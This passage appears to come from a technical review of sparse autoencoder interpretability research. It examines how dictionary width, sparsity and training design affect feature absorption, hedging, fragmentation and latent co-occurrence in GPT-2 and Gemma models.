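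Absorption can happen only when the child has its own latent. A wider dictionary has latents for more special cases, so it has more opportunities for absorption. Absorption also occurs in real dictionaries, more often in wider and sparser ones. For example, in one Gemma Scope dictionary, the latent for words that start with "S" doesn't fire on "short", which has its own latent. Clarke and colleagues suggest that absorption may also help explain why the cluster of number words in Gemma 2 2B doesn't include "one".

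The parent's latent doesn't always stop firing when the child is present. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, its latent still fired on examples with both concepts, but only at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent appeared alone. The GPT-2 Small analysis could miss such cases because it counts activations below 1.5 as inactive. If a parent's latent normally fires at about 4, 22% of that is 0.9. Absorption was also weaker when the child sometimes appeared without the parent. When the parent was present in 95% of the child's appearances, its latent fired at 0.67 on examples with both, so the two latents still fired together.

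Even complete absorption may reverse at larger widths. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that a wide enough dictionary with a suitable L0 will have latents for both parents and children. In dictionaries for two text-embedding models, the latents for some parents disappeared at middle widths and returned at larger ones. If the returning latents fire whenever their children do, co-occurrence between parents and children should rise again in the widest dictionaries.

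### Hedging

Narrow dictionaries also suffer from hedging, the mixing of correlated concepts into one latent. *Feature Hedging* starts with an SAE that has one latent and data with two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second concept appeared only with the first, in a fifth of the first concept's examples, the latent learned the first concept plus about a quarter as much of the second.

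The latent mixes the two concepts because this gives a lower average reconstruction error than a latent for the first concept alone, which is also why mixing happens when L0 is too low. If the first concept appears alone on 30% of examples and with the second on another 10%, turning the latent about 17 degrees toward the second concept lowers the mean error from 0.10 to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the mixed latent fires on the same examples as the correct one.

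Hedging can also make latents co-occur. In another toy model, an SAE had five latents for 20 concepts and had to use the same directions in its encoder and decoder. When the concepts were independent, it learned the five that mattered most for reconstruction. When the data changed so that two of those five always came with another concept, which had no latent of its own, both latents picked up part of the missing concept's direction. Both then fired weakly on examples that contained the missing concept but neither of their main concepts.

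A wider dictionary could give the missing concept its own latent, remove this co-occurrence, and make the two latents easier to interpret. *Feature Hedging* describes a likely example in Gemma 2 2B. After one latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192 and training continued, the new latent responded to CSS, the code that styles web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link CSS files to a page.

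However, more width can replace hedging with absorption. When one concept (the child) is a special case of another (the parent), an SAE with room for only one latent mixes the two. If the SAE has room for both, the parent's latent tends not to fire when the child is present. *Feature Hedging* therefore warns that making a dictionary narrower to avoid absorption will only cause more hedging.

### Concepts that form a continuum

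Some concepts, such as the ring of weekdays in GPT-2 Small, don't divide naturally into separate latents. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that when points are spread evenly around a circle, an SAE with two latents has to use both on every point, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. With ten latents, their directions spread out around the circle and only some of the latents fire on each point.

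*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) compares SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on the same kind of data, points on a circle. Using more latents, each firing on a smaller part of the circle, slightly reduces the loss. Any two latents are then less likely to co-occur, but exactly reconstructing a point between two latents' directions still takes at least two latents. Latents with neighboring directions could therefore remain linked at any width.

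### Which clusters should disappear?

Clarke and colleagues divide the clusters they examined into two groups, which they expect width to affect differently. In the first group, the latents seem to combine to express something that the dictionary has no single latent for. In the second, several latents fire because the text is ambiguous.

Clarke and colleagues' example of composition is a five-latent cluster for web addresses in GPT-2 Small, which fires mostly on tokens of one or two characters. In "twitter.com/e2zNEIdX", "e" is at position 0 after the slash and "z" is at position 2. Four of the latents fire most strongly at different positions, and their combined strengths distinguish characters one position apart in strings of about ten characters. A larger dictionary could have one latent for each position, and the cluster would then disappear. In that case, the researchers note, the cluster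 may reflect the dictionary's small size rather than composition inside GPT-2.

Nobody has yet measured how accurately the cluster encodes position. Clarke and colleagues proposed training classifiers to recover position from the latents and comparing them with classifiers that use GPT-2's own activations.

One example of ambiguity is the "how" cluster, which covers questions, degree and manner ("how doctors can ethically use"). Clear examples mainly activate the latents for one use. Ambiguous phrases, such as "how I train you", split their activation between the latents for questions and degree, while the other latents fire weakly. One interpretation is that the balance between the latents represents GPT-2's uncertainty about the meaning.

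In a wider dictionary, the latents for "how" might split into latents for more specific uses. An ambiguous phrase would still have to activate several of them, so the cluster could grow. Clarke and colleagues note that deliberate ambiguity, as in wordplay and poetry, needs several meanings to be active at once. They also consider that a large dictionary could instead have a separate latent for each ambiguous combination, but those latents couldn't represent the relative strength of each meaning.

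Three uses of "how" give three possible pairs of readings, but if each use splits in two, there are 15 pairs. A composed latent also has a fixed direction. If a phrase is 0.7 of one reading and 0.3 of another, and the two directions are at right angles, a latent pointing halfway between them misses about 14% of the activation's squared length. Correcting the balance requires a second active latent. Composed latents therefore suit concepts that appear together in constant proportions much better than mixtures that vary from phrase to phrase.

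The prediction that compositional clusters will disappear while ambiguous ones persist or grow is untested. Both examples come from the dictionary with 24,576 latents, so they can't show what happens as width changes. An easy first test would be to look for the same two clusters in the GPT-2 Small dictionaries with 49,152 and 98,304 latents, although two clusters are too few to establish a general pattern.

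A larger test would need a way to sort clusters automatically. The pattern of links may help, because clusters that look compositional often have one hub latent linked to several others, as in the days-of-the-week cluster. In ambiguous clusters, almost every latent tends to be linked to every other. But the web address cluster looks compositional and has no hub, so the pattern of links isn't reliable enough by itself.

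### Trained SAEs may not find the cheapest dictionary

Most of the explanations above assume that training will compose, absorb or mix concepts if doing so gives a lower loss than learning them separately. Plascencia (September 2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this kind of prediction on data with 256 known concepts in only 64 dimensions, so the concepts' directions had to overlap. In most settings, some of the concepts came in parent-child pairs. For a single such pair, the best possible dictionary provably merges the two concepts, with one latent for the parent and another for the parent and child together.

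Across 200 training runs in ten settings, no SAE recovered all the concepts. Recovery required every concept to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the share of the dictionary active on an example was 10 to 28 times the share of concepts present. No SAE learned a latent that merged two concepts by the study's definition, even when every concept belonged to a parent-child pair.

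Plascencia trained for twice as long in one setting, and it made almost no difference. Another 3,300 runs with ordinary small-batch training, across the full grid of settings, also produced no recoveries or merges.

Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the number firing per example from about 78 to about 120, but the active share of the dictionary fell from 30% to 23%. An average pair of latents would therefore co-occur less often, even though the wider dictionary matched only 3.6% of the true concepts, up from 0.1%. Doubling the width improved that match more than any other change, but only about six concepts were present per example, far fewer than the number of latents firing in either dictionary.

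These results may not carry over to the public dictionaries, because Plascencia used a single random set of concept directions and a basic ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and counted even extremely weak activations as active. But other designs can fail in a similar way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, using SAEs with the correct width and a target L0 equal to the average number of concepts present. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also found, in *SynthSAEBench*, that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents. They used larger synthetic data with correlated and hierarchical concepts.

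Plascencia leaves open whether the gap between theory and training comes from the encoder, the number of concepts, the finite sample or the path that training takes. A proof that absorption lowers the loss is therefore not enough to predict that a trained SAE will have absorbed latents, or that its latents will co-occur less as it gets wider. The four-concept experiment is better evidence because a trained SAE did absorb the parent, but its concepts had orthogonal directions and one latent each, which makes the problem much easier than in a language model.

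## Do wider dictionaries isolate concepts or fragment them?

Wider dictionaries add latents for concepts that narrower dictionaries lack, but they also split some existing concepts among several latents, some of which fail to fire where they should. Either change can shrink clusters, so lower co-occurrence alone can't show which one happened. Experiments that also check for these failures are more informative.

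### Four dictionaries without co-occurrence

Isolation means that one latent covers one concept and fires independently of the others. Fragmentation means that several latents divide up a concept's cases and none of them covers it. Suppose a sample contains 700 tokens that name a day of the week, 100 for each day. Four made-up dictionaries could represent them like this:

| Latents | Pairs that fire together | Share of the 700 tokens that the best latent covers | Latents needed to cover 95% | Sensitivity |
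|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all days | none | 99% | 1 | 99% |
| One for each day | none | 14% | 7 | 100% |
| One for all days that is silent on Thursday and Sunday, plus one for each of those | none | 71% | 3 | 71% for the general latent, 100% for the others |
| Seven that each fire on 100 tokens with no pattern | none | 14% | 7 | 14% |

Sensitivity is the chance that a latent fires on new text similar to text it already fires on. The clustering procedure would return only isolated latents in all four cases.

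The same dictionary can isolate one concept and fragment another. For example, a dictionary with one latent for each day isolates "Monday" but fragments "day of the week". In GPT-2 Small's dictionaries, Bussmann and Leask found one weekday latent in the dictionary with 768 latents and separate latents for individual days in the one with 49,152. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the individual days' directions.

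The wide dictionary makes it easier to detect Mondays but harder to detect any weekday, which now requires finding seven latents. This is not a serious problem for either task as long as each latent fires on all of its own cases. The last two kinds of fragmentation in the table are the damaging ones, because a latent's examples suggest a rule that the latent doesn't follow. They would lower sensitivity, whereas clean splitting would leave it high.

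### Wider dictionaries learn concepts that narrower ones miss

The best evidence for isolation comes from moving latents between GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls stitching. For each latent in the dictionary with 1,536 latents, the researchers found the most similar direction in the dictionary with 768. They called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was 0.7 or lower. They then added each latent to the narrower dictionary by itself and measured the change in reconstruction error. Bussmann and Leask's earlier post gives the counts:

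| | Adding the latent lowers the error | Adding the latent raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Other latents (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding a novel latent from the wider dictionary to the narrower one almost always reduced the reconstruction error, and adding all 657 reduced it by almost 10%. Most of the other latents increased the error, because the narrower dictionary already represented their information and the reconstruction then counted it twice.

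By these counts, 43% of the latents in the wider dictionary are novel. Some latents would have no close match even without a change in width, since two training runs never produce identical dictionaries. But when the researchers compared dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of latents had no close match, so most of the novel latents probably come from the extra width.

One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbor in the narrower dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, the error in reconstructing activations rises by 0.59 in the narrower dictionary and by 0.29 in the wider one.

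A latent that lowers error adds information, but it may not cover a whole concept. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents also makes novel latents more likely, because the narrower dictionary has only as many latents as the activation has dimensions. The cut-off for novelty is a matter of judgment, and the researchers had to lower it to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

Bussmann and Leask also repeated the stitching across widths, starting from the narrowest dictionary and adding only latents with no close match in the collection so far. They kept about 40,000 of the 97,536 latents in seven dictionaries and left out the other 59% or so because they resembled latents already in the collection. After they retrained the decoder, the collection reconstructed activations better than an ordinary dictionary with 98,304 latents.

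This gain came with a much higher L0. A stitched dictionary with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for an ordinary dictionary with 12,288. If every token had the average number of active latents, the stitched dictionary would have about six times as many co-occurring pairs per token. Adding new concepts therefore doesn't reduce co-occurrence. In an ordinary wide dictionary, the latents that represent old information more sparsely have to offset this increase in co-occurrence, and these latents might be fragments.

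Interpretability is weaker evidence for isolation. Latents inside clusters mostly make sense individually. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a cluster at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on possessives. Three of its latents respond to different kinds of owner: things ("valve's stem"), names ("Fisher's exact test") and people in a role ("plaintiffs' claim"). When the kind of owner is ambiguous, two of these latents share the activation. Each latent has a clear description, but people write such descriptions from the text where a latent fires, and that text doesn't show whether the latent also misses possessives it should respond to.

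### Many wide latents are combinations of broader concepts

The same GPT-2 dictionaries also provide evidence for fragmentation. "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis", which introduced stitching, describes a second SAE trained on the latents of the dictionary with 49,152 latents, with each latent's direction as one training example. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction, so each meta-latent contributed to about 85 of the original latents on average.

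Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby include sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Other decompositions are odder. The meta-latents for the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

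To test the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary narrow dictionary. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from a dictionary of similar size and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

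However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the wide latents' directions, so part of the Einstein latent's direction may be specific to Einstein. We also can't tell from shared directions which latents fire. If the wide dictionary has a general "scientist" latent that still fires on "Einstein", the Einstein latent only adds detail, but if the general latent doesn't fire there, the dictionary has fragmented "scientist".

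Tests of practical use gave mixed results. The researchers checked how well the single best latent could detect known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, on eight datasets. Width had no consistent effect across them. In another test, they removed up to 50 latents related to one category and checked whether this damaged the detection of that category but not others. Scores generally fell as dictionaries got wider, though not at every step. Fragmentation would cause such a decline, because 50 latents would cover less of each category, but the test doesn't rule out other causes.

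### Latents in wider dictionaries miss more of their own cases

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real dictionaries by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. The task is useful because every word has a known correct answer. They trained a linear probe to read the first letter from the model's activations, then looked for the latents that also detected it.

The method separates clean splitting from absorption. In one dictionary, two latents respond to words that start with "L", one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. A classifier that can use both latents works much better than a classifier limited to one, so the method counts them as a split and treats them as a group. To find absorption, it then looks for words that the probe classifies correctly but that every latent in the group misses.

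For each missed word, Chanin and colleagues set other latents to zero and measured how much this damaged the model's answer. They counted a case as absorption if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and its direction partly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

The test detects cases like the latent for "short", which fires in place of the "starts with S" latent. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "S" probe as the "starts with S" latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" information. Removing only the part of its direction that aligns with the probe eliminated its large effect on the model's answer.

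The finding that absorption is more common in wider and sparser dictionaries comes from applying this metric to Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The metric probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases where several latents absorb a concept together or where the general latent still fires weakly. But rates for other concepts could be lower than for spelling, because every word has a first letter that a latent for that specific word can absorb.

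Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without choosing a concept in advance. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated it and asked for ten similar texts. Sensitivity was the share of the new texts on which the latent fired. They didn't describe the latent in words, so a poor description couldn't lower the score.

They applied this to 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 values from about 20 to 200. Mean sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, so latents in the wider dictionaries missed roughly twice as many similar texts on average (13–15% rather than 6–8%). Sensitivity was also lower at lower L0, but the sensitivity ranges for the two widths don't overlap, so the 16-fold increase in width mattered more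 than the differences in L0.

Two checks support the finding that sensitivity falls with width. Latents in wide dictionaries tend to fire less often, so Tian and colleagues reweighted them to give every dictionary the same mix of firing rates, and sensitivity still declined. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven dictionary designs they compared at L0 values close to 80.

The low scores could still reflect poor generated texts. To check this, human raters compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with real examples that did activate it. They rated 79% of the generated texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The check covered only latents with high interpretability scores.

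A larger concern is that Tian and colleagues excluded latents that often failed to fire on their own examples after the text was shortened to ten tokens on either side. This removed 51% of the latents they sampled at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. The decline therefore describes simpler latents that don't need much context. The growing share of exclusions also suggests that latents in wider dictionaries depend more on distant text, which could mean either richer concepts or more arbitrary firing.

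Much of this would not have shown up in interpretability scores. In a dictionary with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, but 82 of them fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

Lower L0 and greater width both shrink clusters, increase absorption, and reduce sensitivity. This pattern supports fragmentation as part of the reason clusters shrink, but it doesn't prove it, because none of these studies measured clustering and missed cases in the same latents.

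### Isolated latents for "May" and "one"

An isolated latent need not represent an independent concept. Clarke and colleagues found the latents for "May" and "one" outside their expected clusters, even though May is a month like June. One possible reason is that "May" is also a verb and a surname. If its latent fires on those uses too, the extra tokens would lower its Jaccard similarity with the missing-space latent that links the other months, possibly below the cut-off.

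The "May" latent might therefore be isolated because the word is ambiguous, rather than because of anything the dictionary learned about months. Comparing the latent's firing on dates with its firing on other uses of the word would test this.

The absence of "one" from Gemma 2 2B's number-word cluster is harder to explain. The latent for "one" matches the number-word probe, which suggests that it shares a concept with the cluster, but the firing patterns suggest separate concepts. If this latent has absorbed the general "number word" direction, it is isolated because the dictionary has fragmented the number-word concept.

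The probe may exaggerate the match. "One" is much more common than "seven" in ordinary text, so the direction of a probe trained on such text could lean towards "one". Training a probe on equally many examples of each number word, or only on "two" to "ten", would show whether the latent for "one" contains a general number component.

Each example comes from a single dictionary, so neither shows that such cases become more common with width. But both would raise the number of isolated latents in a cluster count.

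### Sets of active latents are unstable even when concepts aren't

If a dictionary isolates concepts, adding a concept to the text should add latents without removing the existing ones. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding adjectives to nouns. For example, they recorded which latents were active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" and checked which ones remained active on the same word in "This is a yellow shovel". They built 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives each.

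Adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. The loss was greater in deeper layers, and the first adjective usually had the largest effect. Most of the lost latents in the Gemma 3 dictionaries had fallen below their activation threshold instead of being strongly suppressed.

Absorption could explain some of the loss, if a latent for yellow objects replaced a more general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because the losses were similar in dictionaries whose training is meant to reduce absorption. Some of the loss may also be correct behavior, since a latent for "noun directly after 'a'" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them. This might be why the first adjective matters most.

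The experiment covered several widths, including Gemma 3 dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Bolik and colleagues describe the trends as broadly consistent across models and dictionaries, but they don't compare the losses between widths. The result therefore shows that sets of active latents are unstable, but not whether widening the dictionary makes them more or less stable.

Their other main experiment does allow a comparison between widths. They took words from categories such as birds, measured the overlap between the sets of latents active on each pair of words, and grouped the words by overlap. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from about 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. With the best layer chosen for each dictionary, their scores average 0.40 at both widths across five Gemma 3 models and three L0 settings. The wider dictionary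 scored higher in only 6 of the 15 comparisons.

If wide dictionaries had replaced "bird" with unrelated latents for "hawk", "robin" and so on, the categories should have been harder to recover. The constant score is therefore evidence against severe fragmentation of everyday categories, but only mild evidence, because the grouping depends on relative overlap and would stay the same if the overlap between all words fell by half.

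Bolik and colleagues also ran a toy version with known, independent concepts. They compared the latents active when two concepts appeared together to those active when each appeared alone. In data with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 concepts, the sets matched poorly in very narrow dictionaries. The match improved sharply as the number of latents approached the number of concepts and stayed high after that. Width can therefore make sets of latents more stable when the concepts are independent. The experiment doesn't test absorption, one of the main causes of fragmentation in language models, because absorption needs one concept to imply another and these concepts are independent.

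### Continuous concepts can look isolated or clustered

Several latents may be the right way to represent a continuous concept, such as a position on a circle. In a comment on Bussmann and Leask's post, a reader proposed using co-occurrence to distinguish two kinds of splitting. New latents that often fire together are probably the corners of a shared space, as red, green and blue are for color, while those that rarely do are probably separate alternatives.

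A circle shows how this works and where it can fail. Suppose $n$ latents divide a circle into $n$ equal arcs, and each point activates the two latents at the ends of its arc. Each latent then fires on two arcs and shares one of them with each neighbor, so the Jaccard similarity of neighbors is

$$\frac{1}{2 + 2 - 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

whatever $n$ is. The links join the whole circle into one cluster, which would grow from 7 latents to 24 if the dictionary used 24 latents instead of 7. But if only the nearest latent fires at each point, the same circle becomes 24 isolated latents, and position within each arc becomes part of the reconstruction error.

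A shrinking cluster could therefore mean that a concept is a set of alternatives, or that the dictionary has lost the positions in between. Weekdays look more like alternatives, since a wide GPT-2 dictionary has latents for single days. However, Bussmann and Leask also found latents that cover several days, so the days aren't entirely separate. In the number-word cluster, the strengths of two latents track the size of the number. A useful test would be whether a wider dictionary replaces these two with one latent per word, and whether "three" and "four" can still activate neighboring latents.

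### Measuring coverage as well as co-occurrence

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, offer a simple explanation for both outcomes. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must omit some concepts or mix them together, while one with more latents than concepts must leave latents unused or use several for the same concept. The "make sure" latent fits the explanation for narrow dictionaries, and the overlap between stitched dictionaries fits the one for wide dictionaries.

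But the problem may not disappear at any single width. Common concepts can split long before rare ones get a latent, as another reader pointed out below Bussmann and Leask's post. The right number of latents also depends on whether someone wants to explain text in terms of weekdays or Mondays. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* therefore recommends trying several widths and choosing one for the task.

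Zhang and Wang's results also raise doubts about whether a lower L0 produces cleaner concepts. They measured each latent's share of the total activation on each token. For GPT-2 Small, activation was more concentrated in a few latents at lower L0 in 17 of 18 combinations of width and SAE design. They leave open whether stronger sparsity separates concepts more finely or mainly suppresses the weaker latents, and suppression would also reduce co-occurrence.

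The most useful addition to a cluster count would be a measure of coverage. For a concept with known examples, such as number words, researchers could record what share of the examples the best latent detects and how many latents it takes to detect 95% of them. They could also measure sensitivity, which is how reliably each latent fires on its own pattern. If the best latent's coverage falls in wider dictionaries while sensitivity stays high, that indicates clean splitting. If sensitivity falls too, latents are missing cases they appear to cover.

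The Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 are well suited to this test because they cover many widths and already have sensitivity measurements. Researchers could take the members of each cluster in a narrow dictionary and find the latents with the most similar directions in a wider one with a similar L0. They could then compare the sensitivity of latents that became isolated with that of latents that stayed in clusters. The newly isolated latents should be at least as sensitive as their narrow counterparts if wider dictionaries isolate concepts, and less sensitive if they fragment them.

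Ten generated texts per latent are enough for averages over hundreds of latents but too few to judge a single latent, because the score can change only in steps of 0.1. The comparison should also include latents that depend on long context, which would need longer snippets than Tian and colleagues used. Otherwise, the comparison would again leave out most of the dictionary at a width of a million latents.

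## Does the trend depend on how the dictionary is trained?

Clustering declines with width in both the ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 Small and the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The decline may not hold for newer designs, because several change how often related latents fire together. Most of the evidence on these designs is about absorption or pairwise correlation rather than clusters.

### GPT-2 and Gemma differ in more than the activation function

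Clarke and colleagues found that Gemma's clusters are generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's. On text that activates a Gemma cluster, the most active latents are also less likely to belong to that cluster, so the cluster explains less of the dictionary's activity on that text. They couldn't tell whether the model or the SAE caused these differences. The two sets of SAEs differ in language model, activation function, sparsity penalty and training text, so comparing them can't separate the possible causes.

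Clarke and colleagues thought absorption might explain why the number-word cluster lacks "one", since *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a suite of tests for SAEs, had found less absorption in ReLU dictionaries than in other designs. But after Karvonen and colleagues improved their ReLU training, ReLU dictionaries had the most absorption. They believe the original ones had scored well because many of their latents were dead. Dead latents also lower the clustered fraction, so an older training recipe could affect cluster counts too.

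The language model matters as well. In the full paper, also titled *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained the same seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small. Measures that rely on labeled concepts, including absorption, showed substantially different patterns in the two models. Gemma's clusters could therefore differ from GPT-2's even if the SAEs were trained the same way.

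### Penalizing latents that are easy to rebuild from others

A meta-SAE, which is trained on the directions of another SAE's latents, can break many of them into broader parts. Levinson trains the two SAEs together, so that the main one learns latents that are harder to break up. If $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, the main SAE's loss becomes

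$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{SAE} + \lambda_2 \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The added term is 1 for a latent that the meta-SAE reconstructs exactly and close to 0 for one it can't reconstruct. Its weight is $\lambda_2$, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly it fades as the reconstruction error grows. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps for the meta-SAE.

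For GPT-2 Large, Levinson compared nine settings with an identical SAE trained alone, whose mean absolute phi (the correlation between the firing of two latents) was 0.00227. The changes in that mean were:

| Penalty strength $\lambda_2$ | $\sigma^2$ = 0.3 | $\sigma^2$ = 1 | $\sigma^2$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9% | −3.8% | −3.5% |
| 0.3 | −1.5% | −7.5% | −4.4% |
| 1.0 | +3.8% | +2.8% | +2.6% |

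The best setting increased the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing the real activations with that setting's reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone. The strongest penalty made both the correlation and the reconstruction worse.

The 7.5% reduction is probably an overestimate. Levinson also trained four independent SAEs without the penalty, and their mean phi was about 0.00215, about 5% below the baseline in the table. The best joint SAE, at 0.00210, is only about 2% below that mean, and the other eight settings are all above it. Levinson takes the small spread among the four runs (0.00001) as evidence that the reduction isn't noise, but unless something else about those runs differed, most of the reported effect comes from an unusually correlated baseline.

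Mean absolute phi is a poor measure of clustering because pairs that never co-occur can raise it. But Levinson reports that the reduction came mainly from positively correlated pairs, the ones that could form clusters.

The penalty also seems to separate some meanings. The SAE trained alone had one latent for "too", while the joint SAE had one for "too hot" and another for "me too". A language model's score for recognizing a latent's real examples from its description rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

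The results for Gemma 2 9B are weaker. The SAEs had not fully converged, and the changes in phi were small and mixed. The 8.6% improvement Levinson reports for this model is in the interpretability score, not in co-occurrence.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries of increasing size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The dictionary of size $m$ uses only the first $m$ latents and has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the loss adds up the errors at every size:

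$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

(The full loss also has a term that discourages dead latents.)

This penalizes absorption. Suppose a token contains a parent concept and a child concept, each with strength 1 and with directions at right angles. The parent's latent is in the smallest dictionary, and the child's is only in the largest. If the parent's latent fires, the smallest dictionary misses only the child, for a squared error of 1. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction and the parent's latent does not fire, the smallest dictionary misses both, for a squared error of 2. The largest dictionary reconstructs the token exactly in both cases, so absorption would not increase an ordinary SAE's error.

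Latents should co-occur more when there is less absorption. In a toy model with 20 concepts arranged in a tree, Bussmann and colleagues found that the parent latents of a Matryoshka SAE stayed active when their children fired, unlike those of an ordinary SAE. A Matryoshka dictionary could have more clusters than an ordinary one of the same width because it represents the concepts better, although Jaccard similarity would hide some of the extra links.

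SAEBench measures absorption with the first-letter task, but it also counts partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. For each word, it adds up how much the letter's main latents contribute to the direction that encodes the first letter ($M$) and how much other latents contribute in their place ($A$). The score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

so a word that gets 1 unit from the main latents and 3 from others scores 0.75. Words without absorption score 0, and the dictionary's score is the average. To measure splitting, the benchmark counts how many latents a classifier needs for each letter, adding another only if it improves the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03.

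With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Karvonen and colleagues trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at L0 targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Averaged over L0 values from 40 to 200, absorption got worse with width in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption fell as L0 rose. Matryoshka SAEs had the clearest advantage at the largest width, but above an L0 of 200 they were often no better than the others. Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, so the widest may have been less thoroughly trained. The splitting counts in the table are for one width and one L0, so they show a difference between designs but not a trend with width or L0.

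Matryoshka SAEs also led on two other SAEBench scores, which test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both scores can fall as an SAE trains, so high scores on them are weak evidence that an SAE is better. That paper didn't cover absorption. On synthetic data, where the true concepts are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the concepts best despite reconstructing the data poorly. These SAEs did worse at low L0, apparently because of dead latents.

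The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries also use a Matryoshka loss. Bolik and colleagues found with these dictionaries that everyday categories were equally easy to recover with 16,000 and 262,000 latents. That result may not apply to ordinary SAEs, because they are more prone to fragmentation.

### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once, so two latents with similar directions can both fire for the same reason. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains.

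Suppose two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an activation lies along one of them. An ordinary encoder could score them 1 and 0.8, and both might fire. Matching pursuit picks the latent aligned with the activation and subtracts its contribution. Nothing remains, so the other latent doesn't fire. Consistent with this, Costa and colleagues found that matching-pursuit dictionaries had more similar directions overall than ordinary ones, but the latents that fired together were less similar.

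They measured co-activation with the effective rank of the matrix $Z^\top Z$, where $Z$ has one row per input and one column per latent. If $\tilde{\lambda}_i$ are the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \tilde{\lambda}_i \log \tilde{\lambda}_i\right)$$

Four latents that fire equally often and never together have an effective rank of 4. If they form two pairs whose members always fire together at equal strength, the effective rank is 2. A higher effective rank therefore means that the latents fire in more varied combinations.

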